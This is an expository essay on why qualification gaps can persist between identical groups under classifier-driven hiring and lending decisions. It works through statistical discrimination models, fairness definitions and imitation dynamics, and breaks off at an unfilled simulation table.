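# How gaps in qualification persist between structurally identical groups

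## Classifiers, qualification and what it means for groups to be identical

Employers, lenders and colleges make decisions about people whose quality they cannot see directly. A bank does not know who will repay a loan, so it lends to applicants whose credit score or other evidence is good enough. These institutions now often use a classifier, a program trained on past cases to label applicants "accept" or "reject". The decisions also feed back on applicants, because whether someone builds a credit history or learns a trade depends partly on whether doing so would change the decision. Economists have studied this feedback since the early 1970s as part of the theory of statistical discrimination, and computer scientists took it up in the late 2010s as a problem of long-term fairness. Both fields study how one group can stay less qualified than another when the two have the same abilities,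 costs and rewards.

The hiring platform pymetrics uses such a classifier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play short online games. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Hiring managers are unlikely to give applicants below that threshold any further attention. Because the positive examples come from current employees, earlier hiring decisions shape the next classifier. The study did not test whether the games predict success on the job, so its data can reveal gaps in who gets recommended but not in who is qualified.

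### The loop

A person is qualified if they would succeed once accepted, for example by repaying the loan, doing the job or passing the course. The qualification rate of a group, written s, is the share of its members who are qualified, and the qualification gap is the difference between two groups' rates. The institution bases its decision on a score, which is imperfect evidence of qualification, because it does not observe qualification beforehand.

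1. Some people have qualified, at a cost that varies from person to person, and others have not.
2. Everyone receives a score. Qualified people tend to score higher, but the two ranges overlap.
3. The institution accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold.
4. People look at how that threshold treats the qualified and the unqualified, and decide whether qualifying is worth the cost.
5. The institution retrains its classifier on the changed population, and the threshold moves.

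Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, write the fourth step as an inequality. Let w be the value of acceptance and C a person's cost of qualifying. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people the institution accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people it accepts. A person qualifies if

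w × (TPR − FPR) > C.

The left side, w × (TPR − FPR), is the incentive to qualify. It subtracts the FPR because unqualified people are sometimes accepted too. If a bank approves 90% of the people who would repay and 80% of those who would not, becoming able to repay raises the chance of getting a loan by only ten percentage points, however much the loan is worth. If G(c) is the share of a group whose cost of qualifying is below c, the group's next qualification rate is G(w × (TPR − FPR)).

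The people who respond to an institution's policy may not be the people it has just judged. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, give the example of college admissions, where a policy affects how the next year's applicants prepare. They also note that the applicant pool may change only because different people choose to apply, while qualifications in society stay the same. Models of qualification gaps assume that the qualifications themselves change.

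Step five also poses a difficulty, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless assume that the institution knows its error rates exactly, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their model.

### Where the threshold falls

Suppose the institution gains a fixed amount from each right acceptance, loses a fixed amount from each wrong one, and gets nothing from a rejection. Call the loss divided by the gain k. Let q1(x) be the density of score x among qualified people and q0(x) its density among the unqualified. In a pool where a share s is qualified, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an applicant with score x is qualified:

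odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [q1(x) / q0(x)].

Accepting this applicant pays on average when the odds are greater than k. Assume also that the ratio q1/q0 rises with the score, so that a higher score is always better evidence. Then the best policy is a single cut-off t, at the point where

q1(t) / q0(t) = k (1 − s) / s.

The left side measures how strong the evidence is at the cut-off, and the right side is how strong it has to be. Coate and Loury (1993) derived this rule in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* for employers who assign workers to better or worse jobs. Raab and Liu (2021) use it in *Unintended Selection* for a classifier that an institution keeps retraining.

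For a worked case, let scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for qualified applicants and on −1 for unqualified ones, and let a right acceptance gain as much as a wrong one loses, so that k = 1. (Raab and Liu simulate the same two curves with payoffs that amount to k = 0.8, which lowers every threshold by about 0.11.) The exponents of the two densities are −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2. They differ by 2x, so q1(x)/q0(x) is e raised to the power 2x, and the threshold is

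t = 0.5 ln((1 − s) / s).

The table gives the result for three pools, with each figure rounded separately.

| Share of pool qualified | Threshold t | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

A less qualified pool faces a higher threshold. In the first pool, an applicant with a score of 0.5 has about a 23% chance of being qualified, and the institution rejects them. In the third pool, the same score means a chance of about 86%, and the institution accepts them. The institution need not dislike anyone to decide this way. A broad class of fairness constraints does not reverse this relationship. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* that under these constraints the best policy is still a threshold for each group, and that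 these thresholds never rise when qualification rates rise.

### One rule or two, and what counts as fair

With two groups, the institution can use a group-blind rule, which applies one classifier to everyone, or a group-specific rule, which sets a separate threshold for each group. Under the group-blind rule, s in the formula is the pooled rate, weighted by group size. Under the group-specific rule, s is each group's own rate. If two groups of equal size have rates of 0.1 and 0.7, the pooled rate is 0.4. A group-blind institution uses the threshold 0.20 for both groups and accepts 18% of the first and 59% of the second. An institution with separate thresholds uses 1.10 for the first and −0.42 for the second, and accepts 6% and 73% respectively.

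Deleting group membership from the data does not by itself make a rule group-blind in any useful sense. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features often let a program predict the group. The running example avoids this problem only because the institution sees a single score that relates to qualification in the same way for everybody.

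Two definitions of fairness recur in the literature. One is demographic parity, which requires the institution to accept all groups at the same rate. The group-blind rule above fails it badly, and the institution would have to set a lower threshold for the less qualified group to meet it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group. The result of such a test can depend on whether it is applied to all positions together or to each one separately. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When they tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed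 for Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests.

Hardt and colleagues object that an institution can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. They add that demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier whenever qualification rates differ. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the institution to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and likewise for unqualified people. The shared threshold in the running example satisfies equalized odds because the institution accepts 79% of the qualified and 11% of the unqualified in both groups. Raab and Liu prove that when groups share their score distributions, equalized odds holds if and only if the groups have the same threshold.

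Both definitions concern the current round. A policy is myopic if the institution chooses it for that round only, without regard to how people will respond. Zhang and colleagues count a policy as myopic even when it maximizes immediate profit under a fairness constraint such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Mouzannar and colleagues use the term "dynamics-oblivious" and defend the assumption as realistic, because institutions rarely know how the population will react. Their long-run standard is instead whether the groups' qualification rates converge from any starting point. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) likewise notes that measures of long-term fairness typically compare groups' qualification at equilibrium, a state that stays the same from round to round.

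### What identical groups share

Two groups are structurally identical if they have the same distribution of costs, the same reward for acceptance, the same distribution of scores among the qualified and among the unqualified, and the same way of responding to the rule they face. They may differ only in size and starting qualification rate. Mouzannar and colleagues describe such groups as "ex-ante equal in all respect except for their qualification profiles".

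Groups that are identical in this sense can still have different scores. In the running example, a group's average score is 2s − 1, so it is −0.8 for the group at 0.1 and +0.4 for the group at 0.7. A person who scores exactly 0 has a 10% chance of being qualified in the first group and a 70% chance in the second. An institution that can see group membership therefore makes more profit in the current round by using it, although membership has no effect on anyone's ability or costs. Coate and Loury stress how easily an employer can attribute such a gap to the group's inherent limits when the system produced it.

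The models treat the unequal start as a legacy of history and do not explain how it arose. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), which studies people who can either manipulate a score or really improve, makes a similar distinction in its experiments, where group disparities are historical and access to resources is equal. Its distinction is looser because it counts unequal score distributions as part of the historical legacy.

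Real groups seldom meet the strict definition. Liu and colleagues mention that recommendation letters emphasize different traits in women and men, and that poorer families may have to borrow for tuition at high interest. Studying identical groups is still useful because it isolates the feedback. If a gap can last between identical groups, a lasting gap is not in itself evidence of a deeper difference. Raab and Liu add that a reasonable policy remedy should work in this favourable setting if it works anywhere.

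### Why the gap ought to disappear

If two groups are structurally identical, a group-blind rule should close any gap in their qualification rates within one round. The rule applies the same threshold to everyone, and the groups have the same score distributions, so their TPR and FPR are the same. The reward is also the same, so both groups have the same incentive to qualify. Because costs have the same distribution too, the same share of each group finds qualifying worthwhile. Each group's next qualification rate is G(w × (TPR − FPR)), which does not depend on the group's identity or its current rate.

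Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 and that the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The groups start with qualification rates of 0.1 and 0.7 and face the shared threshold of 0.20. The incentive to qualify is 0.67, so everyone with a lower cost qualifies, and both groups' rates become 0.67. In later rounds their common rate settles near 0.66. With separate thresholds, the rates after the first round would be 0.44 and 0.64. That gap also closes within a few rounds for these costs, but the argument for equality no longer guarantees that it will.

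Liu and colleagues write that in their model, when groups share the same score distributions, "any hiring policy" leads to equal qualification rates and equal hiring rates across groups. This holds if the policy applies one rule to everyone, but it does not extend to policies with a separate threshold for each group, which can keep qualification rates unequal between identical groups in Coate and Loury's model. Because the equality their model predicts does not match observed inequality, Liu and colleagues see reason to study groups whose score distributions differ.

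Coate and Loury recognised that colour-blind job assignment would make both groups invest at the same rate. They set the policy aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer relied on to enforce it. As an illustration, they ask the reader to imagine an outsider judging whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. Classifiers weaken this objection somewhat. Bommasani and colleagues were able to rerun pymetrics's models and compute how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for, though only under a data agreement with the company.

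A gap can persist for several reasons. The institution may hold the groups to different thresholds. People's behaviour may depend on their own group's past instead of a fresh weighing of cost against benefit. Qualified people in the two groups may produce scores that differ in form, which relaxes the definition of identical groups. Chance and learning may also drive the groups apart, since real institutions and applicants work from limited experience.

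## How a belief about a group can make itself true

As the running example showed, an institution that can see group membership will hold a less qualified group to a higher threshold. If that threshold discourages people in the group from qualifying, the institution's low estimate of the group stays accurate, and it sees no reason in its own data to change the threshold. A gap in qualification can then persist between structurally identical groups.

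The idea is due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971) first circulated as a working paper. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the model. Firms have skilled and unskilled jobs, and a worker can do a skilled job only after a costly investment in skill. The firm must spend an amount r to find out whether a worker has made that investment. Let v be what a skilled worker adds to output and s the share of the worker's group that is skilled. Competition drives expected profit to zero, so the skilled wage for that group is

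v − r/s.

With v = 10 and r = 1, the wage is 8 in a group where half are skilled and 5 in a group where a fifth are. The lower wage gives people less reason to acquire skill, so fewer do, and the low share that produced the low wage persists.

Fang and Moro point out that no unskilled worker in the earlier model should take the skilled job, because unskilled workers earn nothing in it once the firm has tested them but would earn a positive wage in the unskilled job. Coate and Loury's later model avoids this problem because everyone in it wants the better job, qualified or not.

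### Phelps's account: noisier scores

Edmund Phelps published *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* in 1972, and economists often cite it together with Arrow's work. Phelps, however, began with a difference between the groups. In Fang and Moro's version, productivity in a group has mean μ and variance σ², and the employer sees a score x equal to productivity plus a random error with variance τ². If both are normally distributed, the employer's best estimate of a worker's productivity is

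[σ² / (σ² + τ²)] x + [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] μ.

The noisier the score, the more the employer's estimate depends on the group's average. Phelps considered a group with a lower average, and also a group with the same average but noisier scores. For the case of noisier scores, suppose σ² is 1 in both groups, and τ² is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The employer then puts a weight of one half on the score in the first group and one quarter in the second. For a worker who scores 2 points above average, the estimate is 1 point above average in the first group and half a point above in the second. For a worker who scores 2 points below average, it is 1 point below average in the first group and half a point below in the second. High scorers in the noisier group are therefore paid less than workers with the same score in the other group, and low scorers are paid more, while average pay is the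 same in both groups.

Explaining a difference in averages therefore requires another step. According to Fang and Moro, Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz added one in 1983 with a model in which workers can invest in their skills before they look for a job. The return on that investment is proportional to the weight employers put on the score, so the group with noisier scores invests less.

Borjas and Goldberg objected that Arrow implicitly assumed perfect screening, and so missed the possibility that screening predicts productivity more reliably for one group than for another. The objection is fair for real labour markets, but groups whose scores differ in reliability are not structurally identical. Phelps's account depends on that difference, so it cannot explain a gap between structurally identical groups. Arrow's account can, and Coate and Loury developed it into a complete model.

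### Coate and Loury's model

Coate and Loury moved the discrimination from wages to job assignment. In their model, everyone in a given job receives the same pay, and employers decide who gets the better job. They did this because unequal pay for the same work flagrantly violates the law and is fairly easy to detect, while unequal access to good jobs is more subtle.

Workers first decide whether to qualify, for example by working hard at school or developing good work habits. Employers cannot observe this investment. Workers then meet employers at random. The employer sees a worker's group and a noisy score, and assigns the worker either to an ordinary job, which anyone can do, or to a demanding one, which only qualified workers can do well. All workers prefer the demanding job, so getting it corresponds to acceptance.

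Employers use the threshold rule from the previous section, separately for each group. Write t(s) for the threshold they choose when they believe that a share s of the group is qualified, and I(t) for the incentive to qualify at threshold t. Workers anticipate the threshold and respond to that incentive. A belief confirms itself when

s = G(I(t(s))),

where G(c) is, as before, the share of the group whose cost is below c.

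Expectations are rational on both sides, in that workers are right about the threshold they will face and employers are right about how many workers are qualified. But group membership is informative only because employers expect it to be. If they had started with a different belief, that belief might have proved correct instead.

Each group has its own copy of the equation, which doesn't depend on the other group. If the equation has only one solution, both groups must end up there, but if it has several, two identical groups can end up at different ones. Fang and Moro remark that the groups could live on separate islands, and they describe the worse outcome as a coordination failure between one group and its employers.

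### Why the incentive is hump-shaped

Whether there are several solutions depends on how the incentive changes with the threshold. Let F1(t) be the share of qualified people who score below t, and F0(t) the share of unqualified people who do. The true positive rate is 1 − F1(t) and the false positive rate is 1 − F0(t), so

I(t) = w [F0(t) − F1(t)].

The slope of this curve is w [q0(t) − q1(t)], where q0 and q1 are the score densities of the unqualified and the qualified. Raising the threshold slightly shuts out the people who score just above it. If q0 exceeds q1 at that score, an unqualified person is more likely than a qualified one to be among them, so the incentive to qualify rises. Because q1/q0 rises with the score, the curve has a single peak where the densities are equal, and the incentive falls at higher thresholds.

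In the running example, the densities cross at a score of 0, and with acceptance worth 1, the incentive at that threshold is 0.68. It falls to 0.48 at a threshold of 1 or −1, and to 0.16 at 2 or −2. At these last two thresholds, qualifying raises an applicant's chance of acceptance only slightly. At −2 the institution accepts almost every qualified applicant but also 84% of the unqualified. At 2 it accepts almost no unqualified applicants, but only 16% of the qualified.

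The two slopes have different consequences. On the right-hand slope, where thresholds are high, a fall in a group's qualification rate raises its threshold and so weakens the incentive, which can push the rate down further. On the left-hand slope a fall in the rate strengthens the incentive, and this tends to correct it. Coate and Loury note that at most one self-confirming rate can lie on the left-hand slope, so the less qualified of two unequal groups always faces a threshold to the right of the peak. (The left-hand slope has a danger of its own, the patronizing equilibrium, in which an equal-acceptance rule holds a group's threshold so low that few members find qualifying worthwhile.)

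Coate and Loury prove that several solutions exist under fairly mild conditions. They assume that costs have a continuous distribution, that nobody can qualify for free, and that the ratio of the two densities is bounded and varies continuously with the score. Each threshold has a required belief, which is the share of workers employers must think are qualified in order to choose it, and a response, which is the share who would qualify if they did. If the response exceeds the required belief at some threshold, at least two self-confirming rates above zero exist, because the required belief is the greater of the two at very high and very low thresholds, and the curves must therefore cross at least twice. This condition holds whenever the reward w is large enough, or the employer's gain from a right assignment is large enough relative to the loss from a wrong one.

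A group would stay at only some of the crossings. Coate and Loury let employers update their belief each round to the qualification rate they last observed, and call a crossing stable only if this process returns to it after a small error. They concede that having more than one stable crossing requires somewhat stronger assumptions than those of the theorem.

### Two rates that confirm themselves

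Suppose that 10% of each group can qualify at no cost, 60% at a cost of 0.5, and 30% only at a cost above 1. Acceptance is worth 1, so the last 30% never qualify. The outcome depends on the 60%, who qualify only if the incentive exceeds 0.5.

| Believed qualification rate | Threshold | Incentive to qualify | Share who then qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.47 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.44 | 10% |
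| 15% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.68 | 70% |
| 70% | −0.42 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 0.44 | 10% |

If employers believe that 10% of a group is qualified, 10% will qualify, and the same is true of 70%. The tipping point between these two rates is near 13%, where the incentive is exactly 0.5. A group that starts a little below the tipping point falls to 10%, and one that starts a little above it rises to 70%. In the last row of the table, employers who believe that 90% of a group is qualified accept its members so freely that only 10% qualify.

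Suppose that employers, out of prejudice, once required a score of 2 from one group and −0.42 from the other. The first group's incentive to qualify was 0.16, so 10% of its members qualified. The prejudice then disappears, and employers start choosing the best threshold for each group's observed qualification rate. For the first group's rate of 10%, that threshold is 1.10, and at that threshold 10% continue to qualify. The other group stays at 70%, so the gap of 60 percentage points remains after the prejudice has gone.

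Everyone involved with the first group would do better at the higher rate. For those who can qualify at no cost, the chance of acceptance would rise from 46% to 92%. For those with a cost of 0.5, the expected benefit, net of any cost of qualifying, would rise from 0.02 to 0.42. Even people who never qualify would see their chance of acceptance rise from 2% to 28%. If the institution gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant, its profit per applicant would rise from 0.03 to 0.56. Coate and Loury prove that, between any two self-confirming rates, both workers and employers are better off at the higher one.

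In this example, both rates confirm themselves only if the middle 60% have a cost between about 0.44 and 0.64. At lower costs, everyone who can qualify does so even at the strict threshold, and at higher costs the 70% rate no longer confirms itself. With the evenly spread costs of the previous section, a group would have to start with fewer than about one qualified member in 15,000 to get stuck near zero. A modest difference in thresholds can keep a large gap open only if many people face similar costs, close to what the reward justifies.

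A shared threshold would close the gap here too, though not always at the higher rate. If the groups are the same size, the pooled rate is 40%, and both groups end up at 70%. If the less qualified group makes up more than about 94% of the pool, the pooled rate is below the tipping point, and both groups end up at 10%.

### Why no single employer can break the pattern

Even an employer who understood this could do little about it alone. Workers choose whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the thresholds in the market as a whole. Suppose one employer in a hundred lowers its threshold for the first group from 1.10 to 0. The group's average incentive rises only from 0.443 to 0.445, and the same 10% qualify. The employer now accepts 84% of the qualified applicants but also 16% of the unqualified, who are far more numerous, and its profit of 0.03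 per applicant becomes a loss of about 0.06. Roughly a quarter of employers would have to make the change together, and workers would have to expect it, before the incentive passed 0.5. Coate and Loury conclude that employers must act together or the government must intervene. A screening company that serves much of a market could in principle coordinate the change, since one decision would alter the threshold at many employers.

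Individual workers cannot break the pattern either. Fang and Moro attribute this to an externality. When a worker qualifies, employers' estimate of everyone else in the group rises slightly, but the worker is not rewarded for that effect.

Competition does not drive out employers who discriminate in this model, because they all hold the same belief and it is correct, so a rival has no mistake to exploit. Coate and Loury leave open what would happen if employers started with different beliefs and workers could choose where to apply. They also allow an exception for an employer whose workers make most of their investment on the job, for example by learning how the firm operates. That employer controls the incentive its staff face and could experiment with different promotion standards.

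### Near-perfect scores remove the trap

The trap arises only when scores are an imperfect guide to who is qualified. If a classifier made no mistakes, a qualified person would be accepted whatever the employer believed about the group, and the incentive to qualify would be the full reward w. Liu and colleagues prove that with a perfect classifier, the only self-confirming qualification rate above zero is G(w), the share of people whose cost of qualifying is below w.

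They prove a similar result for nearly perfect classifiers. Suppose that some classifier accepts at least 1 − ε of the qualified and at most ε of the unqualified, and that the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. The institution then picks the classifier with the fewest errors, so its overall error rate is at most ε. If qualified and unqualified people each make up at least a share m of the group, the error rates within them, 1 − TPR and FPR, sum to at most ε/m. The incentive to qualify is therefore at least w(1 − ε/m). For example, if ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, people receive at least 90% of the full incentive. Provided the cost distribution has no sudden jumps and G(w) is not too close to 0 or 1, the group's qualification rate settles at G(w(1 − ε/m)) or higher.

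The restriction on starting rates matters. If one person in a thousand is qualified, a classifier that wrongly accepts 1% of the unqualified accepts about ten unqualified people for every qualified one. The institution would rather reject everybody, so nobody would have a reason to qualify.

In the running example, scores can remove the gap even when they are far from perfect. If the average scores were +1.1 and −1.1 instead of +1 and −1, the incentive at a rate of 10% would be 0.52 and the group's rate would rise to 70%. Less informative scores can also remove the gap, but by lowering the higher rate. With averages of +0.5 and −0.5, the incentive never exceeds 0.38, so both groups end up at 10%. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, find that unequal outcomes are also hard to sustain in a model with flexible wages when scores are either very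 precise or nearly uninformative.

### Would better contracts remove it?

In Coate and Loury's model, employers cannot vary what workers receive in each job. Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, objects that the unequal outcomes in their model and in Arrow's disappear if contracts can include more terms. A worker could post a bond, which is money that the firm keeps if the worker turns out to be unqualified.

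In the running example, a bond of 1.1 would keep unqualified people from applying, because they would gain 1 from acceptance and then lose 1.1. The institution could accept everyone willing to post the bond without looking at scores or group membership. Qualifying would then be worth the full 1, and 70% of each group would qualify regardless of the group's past. Ryoo takes this to suggest that a market might not support the contracts in the two older models. Ryoo's own model avoids the objection by making workers unsure of their own ability, so they cannot use a bond to vouch for themselves.

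The bond requires that applicants have the money and that the institution can later establish who was qualified. Having the money is a serious obstacle for a group that has long had worse jobs. Qualification is easier to establish for a lender, which finds out whether each borrower repays, than for a firm that may never learn how much one member of a team contributed.

The gap can persist even when wages are flexible. In Coate and Loury's unequal outcome, employers make more from workers in the better-placed group, so competition for those workers should raise their pay. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay laws prevent this. Moro and Norman drop the assumption and let firms compete by posting wages that depend on both score and group, which drives each worker's pay to the output the firm expects from them. In the simplest version, where workers' contributions to output just add up, inequality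 can still sustain itself. A good score in a group with few qualified members is only moderate evidence of qualification, so it raises pay only moderately, and few people find it worth investing to get one.

This does not answer the bond objection. Moro and Norman concede in a footnote that their model "would collapse" to a single efficient and colour-blind outcome if workers could claim their own contribution to output. They have in mind firms that observe total output but not what each person produced. So the theory is strongest where individual performance is hard to measure even after hiring, or where people cannot put up money against failure.

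In Moro and Norman's model, unlike Coate and Loury's, the number of people who qualify in one group affects the other group's incentive to qualify. Moro and Norman assume that firms need both skilled and simple work, and that each kind becomes more valuable as the other becomes more plentiful. When more members of one group qualify, skilled work becomes less scarce and its pay falls relative to pay for simple work, which weakens the other group's incentive to qualify.

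In the paper's numerical example, the groups are equal in size, and a worker's score correctly indicates whether they are qualified two times in three. 10% of workers would train even without a reward. There is only one equilibrium in which the groups behave alike, with 26.9% of each group qualified. In an unequal equilibrium, 54.8% of one group qualifies, but in the other only the 10% who would train anyway do. Firms put everyone from the less qualified group in the simple job at a wage of 0.307, whatever their score. In the other group, a worker with a high score earns 0.576 and one with a low score earns 0.307.

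Average welfare is 0.320 in both groups in the equal outcome, but in the unequal one it is 0.416 in the more qualified group and 0.309 in the less qualified group. The more qualified group would therefore lose if the other caught up, which gives it a reason to resist, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it would lose nothing. The less qualified group also cannot reach the equal outcome unless the other group changes its behaviour. Moro and Norman regard this conflict of interest as an advantage of their model, because it can explain why dominant groups have used laws to keep others out of good jobs. If the more qualified group makes up less than about 21% of the workforce in their example, skilled labour is so scarce that firms would also hire from the other group, and only a legal ban could keep the jobs fully segregated.

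## Imitation inside separate communities under one shared rule

If people decide whether to qualify by weighing the reward against their own costs, a shared threshold closes the gap between identical groups in one round. Few people can make this calculation, because it requires knowing how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, and most know only how things have turned out for people around them. Raab and Liu therefore replace the calculation with imitation, in which people copy neighbours who seem to be doing well. In their model, a gap can last indefinitely even though the groups are structurally identical and one threshold applies to everybody.

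Their example is a regional bank that offers standard loans to several isolated communities. Everyone applies, and the bank ignores where applicants live. Each round, it retrains its classifier on the whole region and picks the most profitable threshold for the pooled qualification rate.

Raab and Liu assume that people copy only others in their own community, so a "group" in their model is a set of people who learn from each other. They warn that these groups may not match groups defined by race or sex. They leave open whether a policy that treats demographic groups differently might lead people to form separate circles of peers along those lines.

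### The replicator equation

Four payoffs describe how well people do. Let a1 be the payoff of a qualified person whom the bank accepts and r1 that of a qualified person whom it rejects, and let a0 and r0 be the same for unqualified people. The average success of the qualified, W1, and of the unqualified, W0, are then

W1 = TPR × a1 + (1 − TPR) × r1

W0 = FPR × a0 + (1 − FPR) × r0.

Neither quantity depends on the community, because the shared threshold gives every town the same TPR and FPR.

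If a share s of a community is qualified in this round, the share in the next round is

s′ = s W1 / (s W1 + (1 − s) W0).

This is the replicator equation, under which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how common and how successful it already is in the group. The denominator is the community's average success. If W1 is 0.9 and W0 is 0.6, a community where 20% are qualified moves to 0.18/0.66, or 27%, and one where 60% are qualified moves to 0.54/0.78, or 69%. Qualifying is equally attractive in both communities, but people in the first have far fewer qualified neighbours to copy.

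"Success" here means whatever makes people copy a behaviour, which need not be what is good for them in the long run. Raab and Liu imagine someone who starts building a credit history after seeing a friend qualify for a loan and go on to run a small business. They also imagine someone whose unqualified neighbours got loans anyway and seem to be prospering from speculative assets. That person may conclude that qualifying is a waste of effort.

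### Where the equation comes from

The equation began in biology. *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull, 1998) credits it to Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker, who in 1978 described animals that inherit a behaviour from a single parent and leave more offspring the more successful that behaviour is. Applying the equation to borrowers requires showing that copying produces the same pattern as inheritance. For this, Raab and Liu rely on a derivation in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (Björnerstedt and Weibull, 1996).

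Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a shorter derivation that shows why copying has this effect. In his model, one randomly chosen person looks at another at each step. If the other person is doing better, the first copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Otherwise, nothing changes.

In a community with qualification rate s, the chance that an unqualified person looks at a qualified one is s(1 − s), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Sometimes the qualified person is ahead and sometimes the unqualified one is. Because the probability of copying is proportional to the lead, the moves in the two directions net out to the difference between the average payoffs. In a very large population the qualification rate therefore changes at the speed

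ds/dt = s(1 − s)(W1 − W0) / Δ,

where Δ is the largest possible difference in payoffs. This is the continuous-time form of the equation. The factor s(1 − s) slows change in any community where nearly everybody behaves alike, since most people there only ever look at someone who has made the same choice.

Other ways of imitating produce roughly the same dynamics. Weibull describes a model by John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which people compare their payoff with one they aspire to, rather than with anyone else's. Those who fall short copy a random member of the population. If aspirations are spread evenly over the possible payoffs, people with the less successful behaviour fall short more often, and the replicator equation again describes the result, at least over limited stretches of time.

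### Why the odds ratio stays the same

The odds of qualification in a community are s/(1 − s). A rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. Since the unqualified share in the next round is (1 − s) W0 divided by the same denominator, that denominator cancels and leaves

s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] × (W1 / W0).

Every community's odds are multiplied by the same number, W1/W0, so the ratio between two communities' odds never changes. In the example above, W1/W0 is 1.5. One community's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the other's rise from 1.5 to 2.25, so the second community's odds are six times the first's both before and after.

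This argument does not depend on how well the bank chooses its threshold. If the bank chose a poor threshold, or kept last year's, W1/W0 would change but would still be the same for all communities. Only a rule that treated the communities differently could change their odds ratio. A shared threshold also satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor who applied that standard would never find anything to correct.

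Several consequences follow at once. All communities move in the same direction in any round, up if W1 exceeds W0 and down if it is smaller. A community that starts behind can never overtake, or even draw level at any rate strictly between 0 and 1, because equal rates would mean an odds ratio of 1. Two communities whose odds differ by a factor R can, however, be only so far apart in percentage points. The gap is widest when their rates lie symmetrically around 50%, where it equals

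(√R − 1) / (√R + 1).

With R = 6, the largest possible gap is 42 percentage points, at rates of 71% and 29%. A gap that starts at 40 points, with rates of 60% and 20%, can therefore widen by only about 2 points under a shared rule, whatever the payoffs are, although it may shrink much more.

In the rational-response models, a community's current qualification rate affected its next rate only through the threshold. Under imitation, the current rate also affects the next one directly, because it determines how many examples members can copy. The shared threshold does not equalize that number across communities.

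### Where the rates settle

A community's qualification rate stops changing if everyone there is qualified, if no one is, or if W1 equals W0. Raab and Liu study the equilibria with W1 = W0, in which qualified and unqualified people coexist and do equally well. Whether W1 equals W0 depends on the threshold, which depends only on the pooled rate. These equilibria therefore determine the average rate for the whole population, but not the rate in each community.

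If two communities are the same size and the balancing average is 43%, then 43% in each is an equilibrium, and so are 63% in one and 23% in the other, or 80% and 6%. With two communities the equilibria form a line, and with more they form what Raab and Liu call a hyperplane. Equality is one of these equilibria, but nothing draws the communities toward it.

Whether the population reaches such an average depends on whether the average is stable. If W1 is above W0 just below the balancing average and is below W0 just above it, the average recovers from small disturbances, provided the steps are small, since very large ones could overshoot. Each split with that average is then neutrally stable, meaning that if something moves one community up and another down by offsetting amounts, they stay at their new rates. Raab and Liu prove that whenever the population settles at such a stable average,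 communities that start with different rates still have different rates in the limit. This is because the odds ratio stays constant, so the gap can close only if both communities go to 100% or both go to zero.

Because stability is neutral, one-off help for one community can lower qualification in the other. Suppose two equal communities have settled at 63% and 22% qualified, as in the simulated case below, and a training programme lifts the lower one by ten points and then ends. The average is now above 43%, so the bank accepts more freely, and unqualified people do better than qualified ones until the average falls back to 43%. By then the communities are at about 58% and 28%. The gap has narrowed permanently, from 41 points to 30, but about half of the narrowing comes from the fall in the community that received no training.

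### A simulated region

Raab and Liu run the model with the two score curves of the running example and k = 0.8. Raab and Liu set the payoffs at 0.1 for an unqualified person whom the bank rejects, 5.5 for an unqualified person whom it accepts, 0.5 for a qualified person whom it rejects and 1.0 for a qualified person whom it accepts. This gives

W1 = 0.5 + 0.5 × TPR

W0 = 0.1 + 5.4 × FPR.

These are equal at a threshold of 0.03, where the true positive rate is 0.83 and the false positive rate is 0.15. The bank chooses that threshold when the pooled rate is 42.9%.

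If two towns of equal size start with qualification rates of 60% and 20%, the pooled rate is 40%. This is a little below the balancing average, so qualification spreads in both towns.

| Round | Town A | Town B | Average | Threshold | W1 | W0 | W1/W0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
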